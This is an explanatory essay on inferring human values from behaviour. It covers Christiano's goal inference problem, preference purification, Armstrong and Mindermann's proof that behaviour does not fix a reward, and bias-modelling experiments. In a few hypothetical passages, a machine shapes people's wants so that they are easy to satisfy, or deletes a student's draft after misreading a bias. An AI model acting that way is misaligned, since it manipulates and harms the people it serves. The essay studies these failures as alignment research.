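Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of people has to be. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This is encouraging for anyone improving such a model. But the model's error is its distance from the truth about how a person acts given what they want. The three accounts of the smoker all fit her behaviour perfectly, so we can't tell from the table which is closest to the truth.

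### Narrow tasks and narrow goals

Christiano accepted that goals can be inferred in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He gave the example of driving from one place to another, and said that such cases had been good enough so far. He doubted that the approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions spread far beyond any simple domain.

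Inferring values from choices may work in narrow tasks partly because something besides the person's behaviour helps to identify their errors. In chess, for example, the rules define winning. A father who leaves his queen undefended against his young daughter may not be making a mistake, but a program could account for this if it had information about how fathers play with their children. No similar set of rules defines what makes a city good.

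About six months after the original post, Christiano distinguished two aims that people often mix up. The aim of ambitious value learning is to learn what a person ultimately cares about, so that a machine could pursue it in ways the person would never have thought of. The aim of narrow value learning is to learn what the person is trying to do at the moment, such as arranging a meeting on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Shah describes the ambitious aim as learning an explicit utility function (much like a reward function) from human behaviour. This function would capture what people care about, so that an AI system could serve those values better than people could themselves. The easy goal inference problem is ambitious value learning with unlimited data and computing power.

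A machine with the narrow aim could help the smoker without choosing between the three accounts. If she asks for an appointment at a clinic, it books one, and if she asks for a lighter, it orders one. It would still need a small error model, because when she misses the appointment, it has to guess whether she forgot or changed her mind. But it can ask her, and a wrong guess does little harm.

Shah thought that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably not the right target. But the narrow aim mostly keeps the machine within goals that people already have. Shah also noted that if safe methods can't exceed human-level performance, people will probably use unsafe methods that can, because there is money in it. Whether this counts against narrow value learning depends on how much better a machine can do by pursuing a person's ordinary goals very competently. It could surely do a lot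 better at booking appointments, but this is much less clear for governing a city, where people disagree about which goals to have.

### Looking inside the brain

The table records only what a person does, so several commenters proposed looking at the brain as well. One imagined an agent with two desires, whose wiring lets only the first affect its actions. No table of its behaviour could reveal the second desire, but examining the wiring might. People could be a little like this, since they keep some desires out of what they do and say. Another commenter wondered whether a desire that never affects a person's actions is a real goal or just a pretence.

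Brain data would rule out some accounts. Suppose scans showed that the smoker's answers to her doctor involve none of the activity that normally accompanies saying something false. An account in which she knowingly lies would then be hard to defend, but the second account in the table would still be possible, because in it she half believes what she says.

More importantly, a brain scan doesn't show which processes are wants and which are errors. It might show a strong signal just before the woman reaches for a cigarette. On the first account, that signal is a craving she fails to resist, and on the second it's her desire for a cigarette. Researchers would need a theory of which brain processes count as a person's values before they could identify values from a scan. One commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggested first working out what values are psychologically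 and how the brain represents them, then turning them into something a machine can maximise. This would be a different research programme from inferring goals from behaviour, and it faces Christiano's worry that cognitive science may find no well-defined thing to look for.

### Leaving the choice to the person

A commenter on Christiano's post assumed that there will be uncertainty about what people want. The commenter suggested that when a preference is unclear or undefined, the machine could default to protecting the person's agency (their ability to choose and act for themselves), even though this will predictably satisfy their preferences less well.

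This is attractive because mistakes would be easier to undo. A machine that follows this rule won't hide the smoker's cigarettes or press them on her, so she can still choose whether to smoke tomorrow. But it isn't obvious what protects her ability to choose. Hiding the cigarettes takes away an option today, while letting her smoke may deepen an addiction that limits her choices for years. On the first account, the obstacle to her agency is the craving; on the second, it is the machine's interference. The rule also applies only when a preference is unclear, and the machine still needs an error model to tell when that is, though perhaps a cruder one will do.

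### Whether there is anything to find

The table fits too many accounts of what a person wants, and there may also be no right account. Economists have argued about this since experiments showed that people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. Many treated such choices as mistakes and tried to work out what people would have chosen if they hadn't erred. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this approach preference purification.

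Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that trying to recover people's true preferences by correcting for their mistakes implicitly assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They mention an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake.

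Their main argument uses an imaginary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. A purifier wants to know which he would choose with full information, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. They therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit. If these facts don't determine which is better for him overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following Joe's inclination and taking whichever is at the front. Even if a rational person must always have a settled preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

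Gambles provide a more mathematical case, known as the Allais paradox. The table gives the chance of each prize.

| Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Suppose they judge a gamble by its average value to them, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. Let *u* be the value of the smaller prize and *v* the value of the larger one, and let winning nothing have a value of 0. Preferring gamble 1 means *u* > 0.1*v* + 0.89*u*, or 0.11*u* > 0.1*v*. Preferring gamble 4 means 0.1*v* > 0.11*u*. These inequalities contradict each other, so no values of *u* and *v* explain both choices.

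Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known model of how people choose, can explain the two choices by replacing each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*). Both are possible if *w*(1) − *w*(0.99) is sufficiently larger than *w*(0.11) − *w*(0.10), so that going from 99 percent to certainty feels like a bigger step than going from 10 to 11 percent. Some economists propose fitting this model to a patient's answers about medical risks, then replacing the weights with the true probabilities to find what the patient really prefers.

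This procedure has the structure that Christiano described, because it takes a model that predicts well, labels one part of it as error, and removes that part. Infante and colleagues question whether that part is an error. People who face these gambles choose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but they know what the probabilities are. If they were told that an outcome had a 1 percent chance and then asked how likely it was, they would presumably say 1 percent. The better fit is evidence that people weigh probabilities unevenly, but it doesn't show whether doing so is a mistake.

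Infante and colleagues accept that some choices may reasonably be called mistakes. Their example is customers who fail to pick the cheapest option when energy companies sell the same product at different prices, because price ranks the options objectively. This fits Christiano's view that goal inference can work in narrow domains. Infante and colleagues also allow that modelling a person as two interacting systems, one far-sighted and one driven by cues, is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. If the smoker has a history like that, their objection is weaker in her case than in Joe's.

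Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets every binge. It seems uncontroversial that she would avoid them if she were fully rational, and this conclusion relies on her concerns, beliefs and regrets, without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues answered him in *On the Econ within*. They acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising, but maintained that his example makes sense only if there is an inner agent.

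*The econ within or the econ above* develops Hausman's side into probably the best available answer. It distinguishes two ideas of rationality. On the procedural idea, a preference is rational if the person reached it by reasoning correctly, which does seem to require an inner process that reasons correctly. On the structural idea, a preference is rational if it fits together with the person's other attitudes, however it came about. A person's purified preferences are then those of an imaginary version of them whose attitudes fit together while differing as little as possible from the person's real ones.

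Suppose the smoker intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires quitting, and believes that quitting is up to her. Structural rationality then requires her to intend to quit. If she intends to keep smoking instead, the smallest repair may be to change that intention, which gives the first account without an inner agent. But dropping her intention to stay healthy would also make her attitudes coherent. Which change is smaller depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of attitudes, and the paper notes that several repairs may be equally close. It proposes using widely shared beliefs about what makes a life go well to help with such cases. That is sensible, but it adds a judgement about what is good for her that didn't come from her behaviour.

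The structural answer therefore explains what a person's real preferences could be, but it helps less with the easy goal inference problem. It starts from the person's intentions and beliefs, while the program has only a table of what she does and says. The program would have to infer her intentions and beliefs first, and the three accounts of the smoker already differ on those.

A recent proposal has a similar limitation. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that people care about much more than they can ever show in their actions, and argues that an AI could predict the rest because human values have a rational structure. It could infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. From the smoker's devotion to her grandchildren, it might infer that she wants to live long enough to see them grow up. This would help a great deal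 with real people, about whom an AI has little information. But in Christiano's problem no behaviour is missing, and the AI would still need a way to infer the first few values. The method also depends on values having a kind of structure that Infante and colleagues doubt they have.

Christiano asked only for a reasonable approximation, so his problem could have a solution even if no inner agent exists. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could construct consistent preferences from people's choices as a useful simplification, as long as they don't claim to have discovered what people really want. A machine could do the same, but there is more than one way to construct those preferences, and whoever builds the machine would have to choose one. Infante and colleagues would prefer a criterion that respects people's choices without reference to any preferences behind them, which is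 close to the commenter's suggestion of protecting agency.

### What this means for learning from comparisons

Two years after posing the problem, Christiano was the first author of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", whose method avoids the problem without solving it. The method is meant for tasks that people can judge, so it only has to model errors in their judgements, and a simple model is often good enough.

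It also partly gets around the limit on imitation, since the backflip agent used its teacher's judgments to perform better than the teacher could. Leike and colleagues later described the aim of this line of work as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, which is closer to the narrow aim than to the ambitious one.

The smoker's case shows where this stops working. If she compares two descriptions of next year, one where an assistant helps her quit and one where it keeps her supplied with cigarettes, and picks the first, a reward model would learn to favour quitting. That may be what she wants, but the training doesn't establish it. Because the model is trained only on her answers, the training builds in an error model that treats her answers as more reliable than her actions.

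## The proof that behaviour alone does not determine a reward

Any desire we attribute to the smoker fits her behaviour if we count whatever it doesn't explain as error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this holds for any person and any desire. Their more surprising main result, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones here, as it normally would.

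### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner combined with a reward function. The reward function *R* stands for what the person wants, and gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner *p* stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habit and bias. It takes a reward function and returns a policy. If *π* is the person's policy, then

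*p*(*R*) = *π*

A perfectly rational planner returns the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, while a procrastinator's planner might return one that favours the next ten minutes. A program inferring what the person wants starts with the policy *π* and tries to split it into a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. As in Christiano's problem, the program already has the complete policy, so watching the person for longer would give it no new information.

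The theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, some planner satisfies the equation. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let *p* be the planner that returns *π* for every reward function.
2. Then *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The smoker might want to quit, to keep smoking, or to do something unrelated to smoking. If her planner returns *π* for every reward function, she will act the same way in each case. Many planners are possible too, since any that returns *π* for at least one reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

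Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. They see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of what is can imply what ought to be without some further assumption.

### What a wrong guess could cost

A machine that can't identify the reward function might still look for a policy that does fairly well under all the candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on this approach for agents whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human behaviour is an equally unreliable signal if nothing is known about the planner.

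The limit concerns the regret of a policy, which is the reward lost by following that policy instead of the best one. Write *ρ* for the machine's policy and *V*(*ρ*, *R*) for the expected sum of rewards it earns under *R*. Then

regret(*ρ*, *R*) = *V*(best policy, *R*) − *V*(*ρ*, *R*)

and for every policy *ρ*,

max over *R* of regret(*ρ*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *R* and *ρ*′ of regret(*ρ*′, *R*)

Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

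The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Suppose that under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best policy earns 8 points, the worst earns 0 and the machine's policy earns 6, so its regret is 2. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the worst policy becomes the best, still with 0 points, and the machine's policy earns −6, so its regret is 6. The two regrets always add up to the gap, so one of them must be at least half of it. The most cautious choice is a policy that earns 4 points under the original reward function, because its regret is 4 under both.

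This is a worst case. A machine with good reason to think the mirror image unlikely could ignore it and do much better. Such a reason could most obviously come from more evidence or a preference for simplicity.

### Ambiguities that more evidence can settle

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the person acts perfectly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated harmless ambiguities from those that experiments can remove.

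Some reward functions differ only in their scale and zero point. In the endless tasks that Amin and Singh consider, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A constant reward function also fits any behaviour, because it gives no reason to prefer one action to another, so no experiment can rule it out.

Other reward functions describe different wants that lead to the same behaviour in one environment. The person clearing plates might have wanted a bare table or a full sink. If there were an empty shelf next to the table, these two wants would lead to different behaviour, because the person could clear the table without walking to the sink. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to find the reward function, up to its units.

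*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what remains open in a single environment under a common model of slightly random behaviour, in which better actions are more likely. Adding

*γ* E[*Φ*(*s*′)] − *Φ*(*s*)

to the reward changes nothing the person does. Here *s* is the current situation, *s*′ the next one, E an average over chance, and *Φ* any function of the situation. In effect, the person gets an advance on entering some situations and pays it back on leaving them. More data from the same environment can't reveal such advances. But according to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

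These ambiguities needn't matter much in practice. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers presumably choose their routes sensibly enough that modelling them as simple planners is roughly right.

All these results assume a known planner. Amin and Singh assume it is perfectly rational, and the other two sources assume it is random in a particular way. When the planner is unknown, new environments don't help, because the program already has the person's behaviour in every situation, and the planner that ignores its reward function fits all of that behaviour.

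Armstrong later gave a less extreme example in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021). A woman bids for chocolate just after hearing the number 60 or 0. For milk chocolate, which the seller calls sweet, she bids €50 after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, which the seller calls sour, she bids €40 and €20. Here are three explanations:

- Milk chocolate is worth €40 to her and dark €30, and the number she hears biases her bid by €10.
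- She values them the same way and has no bias, but she enjoys naming a price close to a number she has just heard, and this is worth €10 to her.
- She prefers dark chocolate, at €40 to €30. The number biases her bid, and so do the words: "sweet" adds €10 and "sour" takes €10 off.

Armstrong lists six such combinations in all, so picking the right one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information beyond her behaviour.

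An experimenter could let her choose which number she hears. If she enjoys naming nearby prices, she should choose 0, which lets her do that and pay less. If she chooses 40 instead, that seems to refute the second explanation, but we can save it by adding another want. Perhaps she also likes to choose numbers that match what the chocolate is worth to her. That sounds contrived, but mainly to people who already assume that bidders want to keep their money and don't have strange tastes in numbers.

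### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Occam's razor seems like it should prevent us from rescuing an explanation by adding one want after another. In physics, some absurd theories also fit every experiment, and scientists reject them partly because simpler theories fit just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a program could find the right planner and reward function by choosing the simplest pair compatible with the behaviour. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

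A simplified version of the smoker example has two situations, craving and calm, and two actions, smoking and refraining. She smokes when she has a craving and refrains when she is calm. The table gives five explanations for this behaviour, with the reward for each action.

| Explanation | Craving: smoke | Craving: refrain | Calm: smoke | Calm: refrain | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Smokes when craving and refrains when calm, whatever the rewards |
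| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Wants not to smoke | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward when calm, smokes when craving |
| Wants not to refrain | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest reward when calm, smokes when craving |

Each planner, applied to the rewards in its row, produces her behaviour. Most people would choose "wants not to smoke". Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the planner-reward pairs degenerate (no wants, perfectly rational and perfectly perverse) and show that these are always among the simplest.

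Every row is short when there are only two situations, but a real person's policy covers an immense number of them. Suppose the shortest program for that policy takes a billion bits. The no-wants pair uses this program as the planner and adds a reward function that always returns 0. In the perfectly rational pair, the reward function runs the program and returns 1 if an action matches what the person does and 0 if it doesn't, and the planner is a short loop that finds the action with the largest reward. The perfectly perverse pair is the same except for two added minus signs. All three pairs are therefore a billion bits long, plus a few lines of code.

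No compatible pair can be much shorter than that. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so a pair of half a billion bits would give a program for the behaviour of about half a billion bits, and the shortest one takes a billion. If *K* is the length of the shortest program and *c* is the cost of the few extra lines, then for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*),

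*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If programs are penalised for long running times, the no-wants pair still scores well, since it takes hardly longer to run than the behaviour itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the no-wants pair, whose reward function is always 0, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the perfectly rational and perfectly perverse pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a program could satisfy this rule by using the no-wants pair in half of all situations and the perfectly rational pair in the rest.

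A machine that chose the perfectly rational pair would infer that the smoker wants every cigarette she smokes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that systems trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. The problem gets worse if the machine can influence people. A complete policy includes what someone does after seeing a manipulative advertisement, and under the perfectly rational pair, whatever they buy afterwards is what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such a machine could do well by its own measure by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy.

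### Opposite wants and the same behaviour

The last two rows of the table show a separate result. Define the negative of a planner, −*p*, as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*

So if a pair is compatible with someone's behaviour, the pair with both signs reversed is too, and describing it takes only two more minus signs. Choosing the simpler explanation therefore barely helps us distinguish a woman who wants to stay off cigarettes and sometimes fails from one who wants to smoke all the time but, against her own wishes, refrains whenever she is calm.

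Opposite wants can also explain the same action when the agent is rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, paying to see his cards. Perhaps she wants his money, and worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and judged from his confidence that he had the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other, and Alice acts rationally under both.

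If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might settle the matter, because one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Otherwise, as with the smoker's brain scan, someone has to decide which part to call preferences. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* adds that the simplest labelling puts nearly everything into one part. If that part is the preferences, the result is the perfectly rational or perfectly perverse pair. If it is the part that selects actions, the result is the no-wants pair.

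The same reversal applies to comparisons of clips. The Bradley-Terry model can be written with a multiplier *k*:

*P*(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*R*₁ − *R*₂)))

The 2017 team's model sets *k* to 1, so the person tends to pick the better clip, whereas a *k* of −1 would mean they tend to pick the worse one. In the earlier example, with sums of 3 and 1, the first clip's chance of being chosen was 0.881. If the sums are −3 and −1 and *k* is −1, the chance is still 0.881. The two versions have the same loss on every possible answer, so neither more comparisons nor an allowance for random slips can distinguish them.

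Developers assume that *k* is positive, and they are nearly always right, since few people try to pick the clip they like less. But *k* may be −1 for a contractor who has misunderstood a game. The researchers would probably find out when they saw the agent lose on purpose, but they could recognise this as a failure only because they already knew the goal of the game.

### How much Armstrong and Mindermann proved

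The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation of the smoker and every other pair takes millions of characters. The results therefore hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages. These can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function, finding the largest number in a list, or reversing a sign. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement is mild. A language that made the sensible explanation very short and the degenerate ones very long would already have the answer built into it.

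The larger gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is far from the simplest, and support this with three informal arguments. Their proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest.

The first argument is that human biases are intricate. A sensible account of them has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what each person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that judgements of rationality vary. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices in the Allais paradox are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's biases therefore contains information about whoever produced it, as well as about the person it describes. The third argument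 is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long looked for a simple way to work out from behaviour what people want, and have failed.

None of these is strong by itself. The sensible pair can be extremely complex and still be the simplest available, because the behaviour is extremely complex too. The failure to find a short method is only modest evidence that there isn't one, since nobody has had a complete policy to work with.

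### The analogy with physics

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used this gap to argue that Occam's razor might be enough. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour runs the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. The no-wants pair has to include a program for her behaviour, so it would contain the sensible pair plus a few extra lines. A search that started with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

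Kokotajlo also thought their argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. They could instead start with an empty universe and a single law that lists everything that will happen, or put the whole history into the initial conditions, with laws that do nothing. These explanations are also only slightly more complex than the simplest one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

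Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts reward functions with theories in physics. An engineer could use general relativity or a theory in which angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, because the two always give the same answers. But a machine that will act on a person's wants can't treat two reward functions as interchangeable just because they predict the same behaviour.

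Kokotajlo replied to this sort of objection that physicists make predictions but also ask what would have happened if, say, someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. A law that just lists the actual history would imply that nothing would have changed. So physicists need the right split between laws and initial conditions, and simplicity seems to help them find it.

A reader of the exchange suggested what may be the best answer. Physicists see the same laws operate from many different starting points, so a general law saves a great deal of description. The program is given only one policy, and never the same planner applied to a different reward function. This difference is real but not decisive, because a person's wants recur across thousands of situations, and an account that mentions hunger once may be shorter than one that lists every meal.

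Armstrong's own answer was that the sensible pair contains more information than the behaviour, an argument he restated in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021). The sensible pair predicts what people pay for chocolate, and it also implies that paying more after hearing a high number is a bias, while paying more for a better taste isn't. The degenerate pairs make almost no such distinctions, because the no-wants and perfectly rational pairs imply that nobody ever makes a mistake, and the perfectly perverse pair implies that everything is a mistake. The program for the sensible pair therefore has to be long enough to produce both the behaviour and a detailed list of biases.

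Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If the shortest program for the behaviour runs the sensible planner, the list of biases adds nothing to its length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that someone would have to give a reason to believe it. Neither could settle the point, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a much better theory of the brain. Kokotajlo was criticising the proof more than its conclusion, since he also suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient. He expected that the simplest account of a person would have many parts, none of them clearly labelled as wants, and that people would have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

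The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo pointed out that anyone can add a pair of cancelling minus signs to any theory, and that science still works despite this. In physics nobody acts differently because of the extra signs, but here they reverse the machine's goal. Which version is shorter may also be partly an accident, since engineers describe tasks as rewards to maximise or as costs to minimise, and neither is clearly simpler. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour happened to use costs, a machine that treated them as rewards would work against that person.

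One bit of information would fix the sign of the reward by specifying that people tend to get what they want rather than what they don't. Armstrong thought that two bits would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But he expected slightly less degenerate pairs to replace them, and a programmer who excluded those too would have more or less specified the sensible pair by hand.

### How people manage it

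People often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes, even though the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This conclusion is slightly too strong while the conjecture is unproved, since people could in principle be finding the simplest explanation. But they need at least an assumption that settles the sign of the reward.

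*Learning human preferences* gives some examples of such assumptions, including that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. Even these seemingly ordinary facts can't be observed without further assumptions about what people's behaviour means. To observe that angry people go red, for example, an observer needs some other way to tell who is angry, and that will depend on how they interpret behaviour.

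Simplicity still has a role once such assumptions are in place. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. Most people would conclude that he wants to look generous, because this is simpler than making a string of excuses for why someone who cares gives so little. But both explanations already assume that he more or less pursues what he wants, so nobody considers that he might want to look stingy and be very bad at achieving that.

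According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treating something as if it had beliefs and desires is a stance people take because it helps them predict what it will do. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that a machine meant to satisfy people's preferences needs a stance with a different purpose, and that the simplest account that predicts what a person will do may be a poor guide to what would satisfy them.

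Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions would let a program infer the rest from data. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine that already understood human concepts might need only one instruction, such as to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably come much closer than other approaches.

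## What further assumptions make inference possible

A program can infer what someone wants from their behaviour only if it also assumes something about how that person turns wants into actions. Researchers have tried assumptions that vary widely in strength, from a formula for one particular bias to a description of people in ordinary language. Judging an assumption requires looking at both what it lets a program infer and what the program infers when the assumption is false.

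### A bias named in advance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to an identical donut shop closer to where she started. A program that allows only for random mistakes has to treat Alice as very erratic to explain this walk.

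Evans and colleagues added a bias called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but when day 30 comes, they prefer the $100.

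The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose donuts give her 6 points immediately and take away 2 one step later, while the café gives her 2 immediately and 10 one step later. With *k* at 1, she values the options as follows.

| Where Alice is | Donuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.10 (nearer shop, 3 steps away) | 1.54 (6 steps away) |
| At the door of the second donut shop | 5.00 | 3.17 (2 steps away) |

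Alice sets off for the café because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A second diner, Beth, has the same tastes but foresees that she would give in, so she takes a detour that avoids the second shop. If the detour makes the walk eight steps long, the café is worth 1.22 to her at the start, still more than the nearer donuts.

The program works backwards from such walks by comparing many possible diners, who differ in what they like, what they know, how impatient they are, how randomly they act and whether they foresee their own lapses. It uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the diners who would probably have taken the observed walk. Unless Alice is erratic, she must like the café more than donuts, because she set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut shop. Beth may instead have taken her detour because she was heading for a noodle shop on that route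 and didn't know it was closed, so the program keeps both explanations.

In another example, a diner chose donuts on two walks out of three, and the program still put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not model the bias inferred that the diner preferred donuts and treated the third walk as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion could easily have been evenly split.

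People also used background knowledge that the walks don't contain. After seeing a diner go to the café twice, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for a walk like Alice's. People without that history more often wrote that the diner hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, or liked the second one better. The experiments compare the program's inferences with people's guesses, because an imaginary diner has no real preferences to check. They are evidence that the program shares some of people's assumptions, but they don't test whether those assumptions are true.

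Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, a common mistake known as the planning fallacy. But a program that attributes every mistake to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

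When the program correctly models a person's bias, however, an irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone standing near a hole, with two prizes of different value within reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so their move gives no information about what they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. Alice's lapse is similarly informative because it puts an upper limit on how much she prefers the café, which a straight walk there wouldn't have done.

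This advantage depends on knowing that the person is an optimist. According to Skalse and Abate's survey, Chan and colleagues also found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

### A bias learned from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network has learned how someone plans, they can infer that person's rewards by adjusting the reward function until the network produces the behaviour the person showed.

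The impossibility theorem rules this out without further assumptions, and Shah and colleagues made two. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, which prevents the program from fitting a new bias to every situation. The second was needed to determine whether the person is pursuing their goal or its exact opposite, and it differed between two versions of the program. One version first learned from tasks in which the person's goals were given. The other relied on the assumption that people are close to rational. It began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

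They tested the idea on 12 simulated people walking through small mazes with seven rewarded squares. Some were impatient, some were over- or underconfident, and half also chose partly at random. The table shows the results for one of them, who gives in to temptation as Alice does. The middle column shows how much of the possible reward an agent could earn by planning with the inferred reward function. The last column shows how often the program correctly predicted the simulated person's next move after the maze's walls had changed.

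| What the program assumed | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 86% | 60% |
| The person tends to choose better moves | 74% | 59% |
| The person's goals are known in some tasks | 91% | 59% |
| The person is close to rational | 88% | 62% |
| Only that the person plans in the same way everywhere | 3% | 71% |

The program predicted the person's moves best when it had only the last assumption, but that version was the worst at inferring what the person wanted and learned almost nothing about it. This fits Christiano's earlier argument that predictive accuracy can't identify the right error model.

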